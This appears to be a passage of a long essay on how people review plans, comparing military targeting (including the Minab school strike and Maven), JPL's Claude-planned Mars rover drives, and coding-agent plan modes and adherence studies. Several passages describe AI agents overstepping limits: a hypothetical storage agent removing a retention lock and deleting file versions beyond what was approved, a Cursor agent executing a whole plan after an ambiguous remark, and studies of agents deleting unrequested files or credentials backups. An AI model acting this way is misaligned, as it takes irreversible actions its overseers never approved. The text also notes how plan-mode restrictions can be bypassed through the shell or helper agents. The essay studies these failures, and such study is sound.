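The commander hears the staff's recommendation and can accept it, change it, combine it with another option or send the staff back to work. The staff writes detailed orders only after the commander approves a plan, much as the rover team wrote commands from an approved plan. Authority is more concentrated than in the rover's approval meeting, because the staff advises and the commander alone decides.

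### Lawyers and rules of engagement

Military lawyers advise the staff while it develops options, and they review plans and targets before the commander approves them. They apply the law of war, under which commanders may attack only military objectives and may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority on when and how military units may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for example by leaving the decision to attack some kinds of target to a more senior commander. If a plan breaks the rules, the commander has to change it or ask for different rules.

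A program can check some of these limits as it would a flight rule, for instance by comparing a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites. It cannot calculate how much civilian harm would be excessive, or determine from a database whether a building listed as a barracks is still one. The rule against moving the rover's arm during a drive concerned a machine that the engineers had built and could measure, but rules of engagement often depend on facts about other people, some of whom are trying to hide them.

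### The air tasking cycle

The air tasking cycle turns the commander's decisions into a daily schedule of flights. Planners start from the objectives, choose and study targets, match aircraft and weapons to them, and issue an air tasking order that lists what each unit will fly and when. Units then plan and fly their missions, and analysts assess the results for use in later orders. The cycle usually takes about 72 hours from the first guidance to the start of flying. Each order covers 24 hours, so a staff is preparing about three orders at any time while crews fly another. Targets that appear after an order has gone out go through a separate, much faster procedure that can take minutes.

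Seventy-two hours is about four times as long as the rover team had at first. However, one order can cover hundreds of flights, and the enemy also has three days to change something. Withholding approval often does more harm than it did with a parked rover, because a mobile target may leave or attack first.

The experts also get poorer feedback than rover planners did. Officers may learn within hours whether a bomb hit the building they chose, but learn much later, if at all, who was inside. An enemy who notices a pattern in the attacks can also change its behavior, so past experience may mislead. Military staffs therefore often meet neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition when they judge the enemy, though they meet both when they judge their own aircraft.

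### What a program can calculate

Some military plans are much more like the rover's than others. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) imagined two programs and asked whether official guidance on buying military software was good enough for each. One was a flight-planning optimiser that used data on aircraft performance, airspace restrictions and weather to find a fuel-efficient route. Mission planners reviewed the route before it went to aircrews. The other program combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator.

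Lugo and Davis argue that reviewers of the route mainly confirm that the software has calculated correctly from known inputs. They can inspect its logic, and the same inputs give the same answer. The operator of the targeting system has a harder job, which includes supervising recommendations that are only probably right and noticing when conditions have changed beyond what the system can handle. The operator also needs real authority to override the system.

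One analyst judged the guidance generally sufficient for the optimiser but only partly adequate on human oversight for the targeting system, because the main acquisition pathway required no document or review gate to confirm that people would be able to supervise and override the software. Because the comparison relied on a single analyst's ratings and both programs were hypothetical, it is a careful policy argument and does not measure how often operators catch bad targets.

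The two cases are also harder to separate than they seem. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, the computer's calculations for the poor Texas route were correct, but they relied on an uncertain forecast. A military route has the same weakness when it depends on the location of enemy missiles. Staffs can more safely rely on arithmetic for the fuel needed to cover a known distance or the number of aircraft needed to lift a given cargo.

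Strike planning can mix calculation with judgement, as an invented example shows. Suppose each missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying a radar. Two independent shots have a 96 percent chance of at least one success, and three have just over 99 percent. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the radar is a decoy, the chance of destroying a real radar falls to 67 percent with two missiles, and a third raises it only to 69 percent. A program can calculate this instantly, but somebody has to think of the decoy and estimate the 30 percent. A reviewer who did so would improve the plan far more than one who asked for another missile.

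### The Air Force's experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments on software that helps people plan operations. It called them DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, and held them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The second and third compared machine-made plans with human ones.

In the second, six industry teams and one military team had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software was about as accurate as humans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to the same account.

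Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the wider programme, gave reporters a less flattering description. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that not all of the machine's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Both descriptions could be true, since people may have made just as many mistakes. But a reviewer needs more expertise to catch a wrong sensor than an absurd plan.

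The third experiment, in September 2025, came closer to full courses of action. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft to other bases. The viability figures below come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which is again the official account.

| Experiment | Planner | Time | Plans judged viable |
|---|---|---|---|
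| Second | People | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | No figure given |
| Second | Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people (official account); not all (Claude) |
| Third | People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Third | Software | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool |

The 97 percent figure is for one of several tools, and the official account gives no figure for the others. It also doesn't name the judges or give the number of plans they assessed. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force did the evaluation itself. Knowing which plans came from the software could have affected the judges' ratings, and neither account mentions hiding this from them.

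Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, gave Breaking Defense several reasons to be careful with the comparison. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and given them one hour to solve problems that spanned several branches of the military. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets with each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. People forgot or misremembered some of these details under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of the material so its software could use it.

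These conditions favoured the software partly because they limited what it had to consider. Someone had already listed the weapons and estimated their chances against each target, as JPL's engineers had listed the rover's activities and their power use. The organisers added weather by hand, through scripted events such as an airfield closing. The result is good evidence that software can quickly combine facts that people have supplied and checked, but much weaker evidence about plans where the facts are in dispute. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

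The experiments were meant to study review as well as speed. In a copy of the Air Force's call for proposals on BidNet Direct, the questions for the round on courses of action include how accurate the combined human-machine team's decisions were and how confident the operator was in them. But the published figures are for people and software separately, so they do not show how many of the software's bad plans an operator caught or how many good ones an operator spoiled. One participant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust. The organisers hoped trust would rise, but that would help only if operators could still find what the plans lacked.

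The number of plans is another difficulty. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and reviewing each for 30 seconds would take a person two and a half hours per problem. Nobody would work that way, so the software has to rank the options first. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes two roles. A human in the loop helps create the decision, while a human on the loop makes a final choice after the computer has sorted and prioritised the recommendations. Rover planners avoided an arrangement close to the second role when they did not use the "plan all" command.

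The Air Force ran further experiments in 2026. After one in May, Ohlund again reported faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way in July (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

### Target lists in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began large-scale attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long reviewers had for each target, because staff prepared many targets beforehand and could work in parallel. Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, says in Newsbeast's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* that the US carried out about 2,000 strikes in Iran in four days, while the coalition against Islamic State took six months to reach that number.

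Staff used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting task, weighed the available forces and presented a commander with options. Users could also ask it questions in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude.

Officials have said little about how well this worked. A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance.

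Independent reporting has concentrated on a strike on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg later reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry, citing more than two dozen current and former officials, and Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays its findings. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures showed that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017, and that the site had a football field and brightly painted structures the following year.

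An American analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that did not feed the targeting database. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target on its own.

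The mistake predated the plan by years, so this is not a clear case of a commander approving a target that a machine had invented. Maven reportedly helped staff work faster and led some of them to believe wrongly that it was checking the data. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, again citing Bloomberg, says that preparing proposed target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven helped condense much of that work into minutes.

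These outlets all rely on the same Bloomberg report, so their agreement adds little confirmation. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, the Pentagon has not published the inquiry they described, and some of them may have had reasons to blame the software or the hurry.

### Would a slower review have caught it?

A large attack at the start of a war may destroy enemy forces before they disperse, but that reason for hurrying did not apply to a building that had been in the database for years. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays officials' view that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. If they are right, the deadline came from the size of the campaign, and staff could probably have held back a fixed site with old imagery with little military disadvantage.

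More time alone would not have been enough. The analyst in 2019 had no such deadline, and according to Zee News, people reviewed the building again in later years but nobody corrected the main database. A reviewer who had three days and checked the target against that database would have found that they agreed. As with the wrong settings on Mars Global Surveyor, the plan relied on stored information that nobody had corrected.

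Like the rover team, the US military had reviewers who looked for a particular fault. Its civilian harm mitigation teams map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. The Pentagon had cut these teams, and officials told Bloomberg that no member reviewed the Minab site before the attack. It was the teams' job to look for places like the school there, though they might have missed it too.

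Such a check need not take an impractical amount of staff time. Suppose that 10 entries on a list of 1,000 targets are out of date, and that an analyst needs 30 minutes to look for recent evidence about each site. Checking the whole list would take 500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in one ten-hour shift. Four of the rover team's early science meetings used more staff time than that. The analysts would not find every mistake, because recent pictures can mislead and an enemy can hide weapons in a school, but they might find the ten outdated entries, which comparing the list with the database would never reveal.

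One disastrous strike isn't enough to estimate an error rate for the campaign, which had hit 13,000 targets by the end of its first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). There is also no figure for how often military review caught errors in slower wars. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who says that the targeting systems mainly generate as many potential high-value targets as possible and do not address whether faster strikes lead to victory. Even if the target list had no mistakes, the commander who chose the course of action would still have to judge whether faster strikes would help win the war.

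Rules, experts and a cycle seem to compensate only partly for an open domain, and only while someone uses them to collect new facts. A reviewer can use the rules to identify which facts matter, such as whether a building is a school, and the cycle can leave time to find out. When a staff uses the same rules and meetings to compare a plan with its own records, the review resembles the rover team's but lacks the accurate model that made the rover team's comparisons trustworthy. Routes, fuel and cargo are exceptions because the records for them can be nearly as good as JPL's model of its rover.

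## What changes when a language model writes the plan?

In December 2025, JPL had a language model, Anthropic's Claude, choose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover, and kept its own checks and reviewers in place. Waypoints are the points on a route where the rover starts a new set of instructions. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, along the rim of Jezero Crater. People had planned rover routes for the previous 28 years, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

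A company might give the same kind of model a job very unlike a rover drive, such as cutting the company's cloud storage bill. The model may write an equally tidy plan, but the person approving it lacks most of what helped the rover drivers.

### Two drives on Mars

JPL's engineers set up the work in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can run commands and edit files. A single prompt wasn't enough, so the engineers first gathered data and lessons from years of driving the rover and gave them to the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

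Claude then analysed pictures from HiRISE, a camera on a Mars orbiter, along with data on the slope of the ground. It had to pick out bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features that affect a drive. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

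The engineers ran these commands through a simulation that the Perseverance team uses every day, and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic describes this as a way to project the rover's positions and predict hazards, while NASA JPL describes it as a check that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. One simulation could do both, but compatibility is a weak test of a route, because the flight software could accept a valid command to drive into soft sand.

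The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and, in Anthropic's account, needed to make only minor changes. In one of these, the rover drivers split the route more finely than Claude had at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. The team then sent the plans to Mars.

The drivers corrected the route because they had better information about the corridor. A careful reviewer with only the orbital images might have approved Claude's route unchanged. NASA JPL states that the model used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account unless JPL means only the orbital data. Neither organisation says whether the simulation had flagged the corridor, or whether the original route would have put the rover in danger.

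### The conditions on Mars barely changed

The domain was as closed as before. Claude had to write its route in the rover's command language, and JPL already had a working model of the vehicle. The change that Anthropic describes the drivers making concerned the terrain, which was still the least certain part, as it had been for Spirit.

Neither account mentions flight rules by name, but the drive commands went through JPL's existing process, so the usual rules presumably applied. When Perseverance landed, people still had to check plans against many of these rules by hand, and having a language model write the waypoints would not have changed that.

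Reviewers had few plans to check, because there were only two drives in three days. If they had rejected either route, the rover would have stayed safely parked. They had to decide before each drive because a signal took about 20 minutes to travel each way. During the second drive, which lasted two and a half hours, a driver who saw trouble in the data could not have stopped the rover until about 40 minutes after the trouble began. At its average speed, the rover would have gone another 66 metres by then.

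The reviewers were also experts who could plan a route themselves. This condition may be the hardest to keep if the method becomes routine. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time, and Anthropic expects operators to use the time saved, including time saved on training, for more drives and more science. But drivers learn about terrain partly by planning routes and seeing how they turn out. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, pilots who sketched their own routes noticed risks that others overlooked when given a finished route. A driver who has only reviewed Claude's routes may be worse at spotting a bad corridor.

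The team could instead spend the time saved on review. Suppose drawing a route takes two hours and reviewing it takes 30 minutes. Halving the drawing time frees an hour, enough to triple the review time. If the team uses that hour to plan more drives, each reviewer gets more routes to check and no extra time for any of them.

Two drives are too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that got a rover into trouble on 30 percent of drives would still complete two without incident about 49 percent of the time. The rover also drove the corrected routes, so its success is evidence about Claude and the drivers together. Nearly everything known about the demonstration comes from the organisations that ran it, and press reports such as *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) rely on their statements. Neither organisation appears to have published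 a technical paper. It would help to know how many drafts the engineers rejected, how long the review took, and how Claude's routes compared with ones that people drew for the same ground.

The drives suggest that a mission can replace the planner and still keep the review. They are much weaker evidence about jobs that have no model of the vehicle, no separate command check and no expert drivers.

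### A plan to cut a storage bill

Imagine a company that keeps two million files with a cloud provider and pays $2,000 a month. A manager asks an agent to reduce the bill. The agent looks through the account and proposes this plan:

1. List the company's storage folders and the cost of each.
2. Find files that nobody has used in the last 90 days.
3. Move old backups to a cheaper type of storage.
4. Delete unused files and temporary data.
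5. Check that everything still works and report the savings.

The manager could read this plan in 15 seconds and reasonably find nothing wrong with it. Some developers deliberately keep plans this short. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning feature for spreadsheets that limits plans to seven steps of one sentence each, without low-level details, to make them easy for users to read and edit.

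But the manager can't tell what "used" means in step 2. Some storage services record when a file last changed but not, by default, when anyone last read it. If the agent goes by the date of the last change, a price list from 2023 will count as unused even if the company's website reads it every minute. A log of when files were read would help, but 90 days might still be too short. A file that auditors open once a year would look unused for 275 days of the year.

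The plan also doesn't show what depends on the files, because it lists only the files and their dates and sizes. Another team's program may look for one of them by name. The company's recovery procedure may need a backup within an hour, while the cheaper storage takes several hours to return it. The people who know about these dependencies may be in other departments and unaware that there is a plan to approve.

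Listing every file in the plan would not solve this by itself. Suppose step 4 covers 400,000 files and the company still needs 400 of them. If the manager opened 100 at random, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none of them was needed. Even if one was, the manager would have to recognise it.

The agent may also add steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. It might find that a folder has a retention lock, a setting that prevents deletion for a fixed period. It could leave the folder alone, ask the manager, or try to remove the lock. It might also discover that the service keeps old versions of deleted files, which still cost money. Deleting those versions and turning off version history would reduce the bill further, but nobody could then undo step 4. Removing the lock and deleting the old versions would both serve the goal that the manager approved, but the manager would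 never have had a chance to refuse them.

Some agents can revise their plans during the work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that can call its planner again for a revised plan after an unexpected problem, such as a failed test or a conflict between software packages. This is sensible, since continuing with a plan after learning that it is wrong could do more damage, but the manager approved only the earlier version.

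A rover plan omitted details too, but the team reviewed the finished commands before sending them. In the storage example, the agent may fill in the details as it works, so the command that deletes the files may not exist when the manager approves the plan.

Some conditions are no worse. A storage service has a documented set of operations, so the agent's actions can be as well defined as a rover's, though nobody has modelled what the files mean to the company. Waiting also costs little. If the plan would save $600 a month, a day's delay costs about $20, so the manager could easily spend a week asking other teams about their files. The manager could also interrupt the agent in the middle of a mistake, which Perseverance's drivers could not do with the rover, but this helps only if the manager is watching and the deletion takes longer than a few seconds.

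### What a plan mode holds back

The storage plan also depends on plan adherence, meaning how closely the actions carried out match the approved plan. Rover reviewers could mostly assume close adherence because the approved command file fixed the instructions the rover would receive. An agent usually works from a text plan that describes what it intends to do, and it may revise that intention.

Perseverance's AutoNav system steers the rover around obstacles between waypoints, so a fixed command file did not determine every turn of its wheels. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows an animation that rover planners use to see why the rover took one path over others. NASA's map of the second drive shows the actual track very close to the planned one, which has seven waypoints. AutoNav had some freedom between these points, but it had no authority to choose a different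 rock for the mission to study.

By contrast, *what is plan mode* (2025) described a plan in Claude Code as effectively a text file with no further structure. An agent that works this way chooses each action based on the plan, the user's messages, file contents and the results of its earlier actions, so the plan is one influence among several.

In plan mode, an agent drafts a plan and waits for the user's approval before making changes. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a fairly strict version in Google's coding agent. During planning, the agent can search and read files but cannot modify any except its own plans. It can also ask the user questions, which might clarify what "unused" means.

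Other plan modes block fewer actions. xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that the mode restricts the agent's editing tools but not the shell, the program that runs typed commands, so a shell command can still write to a file. The editing block also doesn't apply to helper agents that the main agent starts. An agent would probably delete cloud files with a shell command, which a block on editing tools wouldn't stop. The user's other permission settings would determine whether the agent had to ask first.

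Developers have also tried different ways to keep an agent in plan mode. In late 2025, Claude Code repeatedly reminded the agent that it was in read-only mode but left its file-writing tools available. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* delegates planning to a separate agent that is never given file-writing tools. Its developers had found an earlier design brittle because the agent sometimes got stuck in plan mode until someone intervened.

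Kumar and colleagues separated planning from execution for a similar reason. When they gave one agent instructions for both, it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning or edit the plan while executing it. They therefore built a planner with no tools for changing the spreadsheet and an executor that could read the plan and mark steps as done, but not rewrite it. This protects the plan's text but doesn't guarantee that the executor's actions will match it.

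### What counts as approval?

In Kumar and colleagues' prototype, the plan runs only when the user presses "Execute Plan". The user can also run the plan up to a chosen step and inspect the result. In the storage example, the manager could stop after step 2 and see which files the agent considered unused before letting it delete any.

The boundary was much less clear for a user of Cursor, a programming tool with its own plan mode. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, a bug report about a version from March 2026, the user says the agent suggested a heading for the plan document. The user replied, "let's use it", meaning that the agent should add the heading to the plan. The agent instead carried out the whole plan and changed the user's files.

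Cursor's staff asked whether the user had enabled automatic switches from planning to execution. The user posted the settings and later reported that another switch had occurred without a confirmation prompt. The staff could not reproduce the problem but later said that an update had addressed it. One bug report cannot establish how often this happened, but it illustrates the risk of treating an ordinary remark, such as agreement to the wording of a heading, as approval to execute. The rover team avoided that risk by making transmission a separate act with its own sign-off.

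According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code gives the user a menu with options to approve the plan and let the agent proceed in "auto mode", approve it and review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. The agent cannot edit files until the user approves the plan, except in some sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks.

Two of these choices approve the plan and also set how the agent will be supervised. A manager who likes the storage plan may choose auto mode without thinking much about how it changes supervision. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous, while the agent is encouraged to continue without asking clarifying questions. Shift+Tab can also cause confusion because it normally leaves plan mode, but on the approval screen it approves the plan.

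The second model would offer some protection in the storage example because it blocks mass deletion on cloud storage by default. A user can lift many such blocks, but has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, a command that can overwrite other people's changes to shared code. "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't name the branch. By the same standard, "delete unused files" would probably be too vague unless the user also named the folders.

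However, checking an action against the user's request is different from checking it against an approved plan. Turning off the version history would fit a request to cut the storage bill even if no step in the plan mentioned it. A limit the user states in conversation can also be lost, because the reviewing model rereads it from the session record for each check, and the software may shorten that record when it grows too long. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

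### How closely do agents follow their plans?

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs by a coding agent running on one of four language models. In the standard version, the agent's instructions contained a plan that nothing forced it to follow: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix.

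The score for following the plan is the cube root of the product of three fractions, called coverage, order and fidelity. Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share of planned phases that first appeared in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds a type of work that was not in the plan. An agent that finds the code and fixes it but never writes or runs a test scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall.

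Compliance differed by model. Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding, usually did all four phases in order but added other work. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially on easier problems. When Liu and colleagues removed this test from the plan, both models still wrote one in many attempts. On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13 percent lower on average, though this comparison used only 31 problems.

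Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. This fits the suggestion that the plan loses influence as file contents and error messages pile up, although the other three models' compliance scores barely changed.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had each agent choose a type of plan, write it out, and then receive it as text while working. They counted a plan as preserved if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. Their summary reports that agents preserved their plans in 22 to 45 percent of attempts on three of the four sets of tasks, though the full results include 12 percent for one model on software bugs. On the fourth set, which involved using websites, the full results ranged from 42 to 68 percent.

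Longer plans fared worse. The table shows the results for simulated household tasks. The third column gives the calculated results for plans of six or seven steps if agents were as likely to follow each step as in the shorter plans.

| Model | 4–5 steps: preserved | 6–7 steps: expected | 6–7 steps: preserved | 8–10 steps: preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 37% | 24% | 21% | 0% (few plans) |
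| Qwen3.6-35B | 37% | 23% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50% | 36% | 5% | 0% |

A longer plan gives an agent more chances to depart from it, which is roughly enough to explain DeepSeek-V4's drop at six or seven steps. The other two models dropped much further. They may have lost track of longer plans, or the tasks that needed long plans may have been harder.

These figures are less exact than they look. Two people judged whether the agent had preserved the plan in a sample of 100 attempts. They agreed only modestly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic check's verdicts matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other. If people can't agree afterwards whether an agent followed a plan, the plan was probably too vague to hold the agent to.

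Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the quality of the household plans. The ratings barely correlated with whether the agent completed the task. The strongest correlation they report is 0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in success. Human experts might be better judges, but this result is a reason to doubt that reviewers can predict much about whether a plan will work from how well it reads.

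Neither study used human-approved plans or tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so their percentages are not failure rates for current plan modes. Some departures from the plan were also useful. Liu and colleagues found bugs that agents fixed only when they had no plan, often because the planned test was wrong and had kept them repeating the same steps. The rover team also changed its plans, but only before the rover acted on them.

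The scores can also be lower for a harmless departure than for a dangerous one. Suppose the storage agent carries out all five steps and then turns off the version history. If each step counts as a phase, it scores 0.94 on Liu and colleagues' formula. An agent that does the first four steps and forgets the final report scores 0.86. Oota and colleagues' check allows extra actions, so it would count the first agent's run as a preserved plan. Both methods could also miss that step 4 had deleted the wrong files, since deleting files was in the plan.

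Complaints from users show that agents also depart from plans outside experiments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reported failures. It classed 763 of them (11.5 percent) as execution deviation, which includes departures from a plan agreed with the user. The paper does not treat such counts as an estimate of how common the problem is, because people rarely post about a plan that an agent followed correctly. In 2026, developers also reported that some of their own models had exceeded their authorised scope.

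Clearer limits can sharply reduce the actions an agent takes without being asked, at least in tests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and looked for actions that nobody had requested, such as deleting unrelated files or an old backup of credentials. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to do, but it took them in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. The paper warns that an agent given explicit limits may simply be matching its actions to the text, so the result of zero is little evidence of its own judgement about where to stop. Explicit limits would still be useful in the storage plan, because an instruction such as "Delete the files in these three folders and change no settings" gives the agent a limit to match and shows the manager which folders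 to ask other teams about.

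## What happens when people approve the plans of language-model agents?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave people a job much like the storage manager's. They analysed the work of 248 online participants, who each did six simulated errands with an agent: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment.

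The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group had to accept the plan and the actions unchanged. Another could approve or correct each action before it ran, a third could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps, and the last could do both. Nobody could return to the plan once the agent had started. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and every correct result.

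The table shows how often each errand ended correctly. The researchers chose three errands where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was sound.

| Errand | Agent's plan | No involvement | Approved actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
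| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, involving people made little difference. It helped on some errands and did damage on others.

The currency errand required two trades, but the plan put both into one step. The agent took only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it would always miss a trade. Splitting the step would fix the plan, but only 10 to 13 percent of the participants who could edit the plan got the right result.

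Editing also lowered the average quality of all three plans that had nothing wrong with them. On the alarm task, the success rate dropped from 95 percent to 75 percent when people edited the plan and then let the agent carry it out.

The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but when carrying it out, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Editing the plan could not prevent this, but approving each action gave people a chance to notice the mismatch and raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent. Across all the errands, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan. A model from late 2026 would probably make far fewer such mistakes.

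### Plans that looked fine

He and his colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They called trust calibrated if someone trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. All four groups scored about 50 percent, which is what random guessing would give.

The figures for the two groups that could not edit imply that people trusted the plans about 87 percent of the time, whether the plans were sound or flawed.

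This measure is a little unfair to the participants because it compares their trust with an expert's rating of the plan and doesn't account for whether the plan worked. The flawed credit card plan worked 78 percent of the time without human help, so trusting it was reasonable. The sound plan for Japan nearly always failed, yet anyone who trusted it counted as well calibrated. The currency plan is a better test because it could not work as written, and 80 to 89 percent of the people in these two groups trusted it.

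Participants often missed the fault, but mostly not out of laziness. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could approve actions, 114 corrected or replaced at least one. The researchers blame the plans' appearance, since every plan had a clear structure and covered most of the request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

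People who edited plans were less confident in them than people who could not edit them, and found the work more demanding and frustrating. Their lower confidence did not make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

### Asking the model to try again

A user who doubts a plan can ask the model to revise it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested how this affects the user's judgement. They asked 30 online participants to accept or reject plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. The domain was closed, and a patient reader could check any plan by following its steps.

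Some plans came from a classical planner, a program that searches systematically through the possible moves, and these were always correct. Others came from the language model GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong by design. In one version, participants chose one of two steps and the model rewrote the plan from that point, though the new plan could still be wrong.

Participants judged 76 percent of the ordinary GPT-4o plans correctly, but only 69 percent after a rewrite. Their average trust was higher with the rewrite, at 4.45 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale. Chen and colleagues suspect that people expected the model to have corrected itself and therefore read the new plan less critically. This is plausible, but the experiment barely supports it, because neither difference was statistically significant and the fall in accuracy amounts to about four judgements out of 60.

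Explanations appeared to help, raising accuracy to 88 percent, a significant result. But participants judged each plan after reading an explanation that told them whether it was right, for example that the robot had failed to move a certain ball. The researchers had made sure the explanations were true. A real agent that misunderstands its own plan would explain it wrongly, and this experiment does not show whether people would notice.

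Participants also scored 88 percent on the classical planner's plans, but accepting every one would have scored 100 percent. Participants' scores on both planners' plans therefore depend partly on how willing they were to accept a plan.

### Repairing a plan by hand

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 13 volunteers with more experience of language models. They worked at an industrial research lab and used such models every day. The researchers built a prototype called AMBIPOM, which draws a plan as a diagram. Each box is a task for one specialised agent, and lines show which results feed into which tasks.

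Each volunteer answered eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in a Harry Potter book. The plans they received could contain errors, which they had to repair before submitting an answer. Ten of the 13 preferred to inspect a plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. That approach is sensible when the worst outcome is a wrong answer, but not when running the plan could delete files a company needs.

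The volunteers used a simple version of the tool for half the questions and a fuller version for the rest, which let them give feedback on part of a plan and could merge or split boxes automatically. They got 71 percent of the answers right with the simple version and 64 percent with the fuller one, a difference of only four answers.

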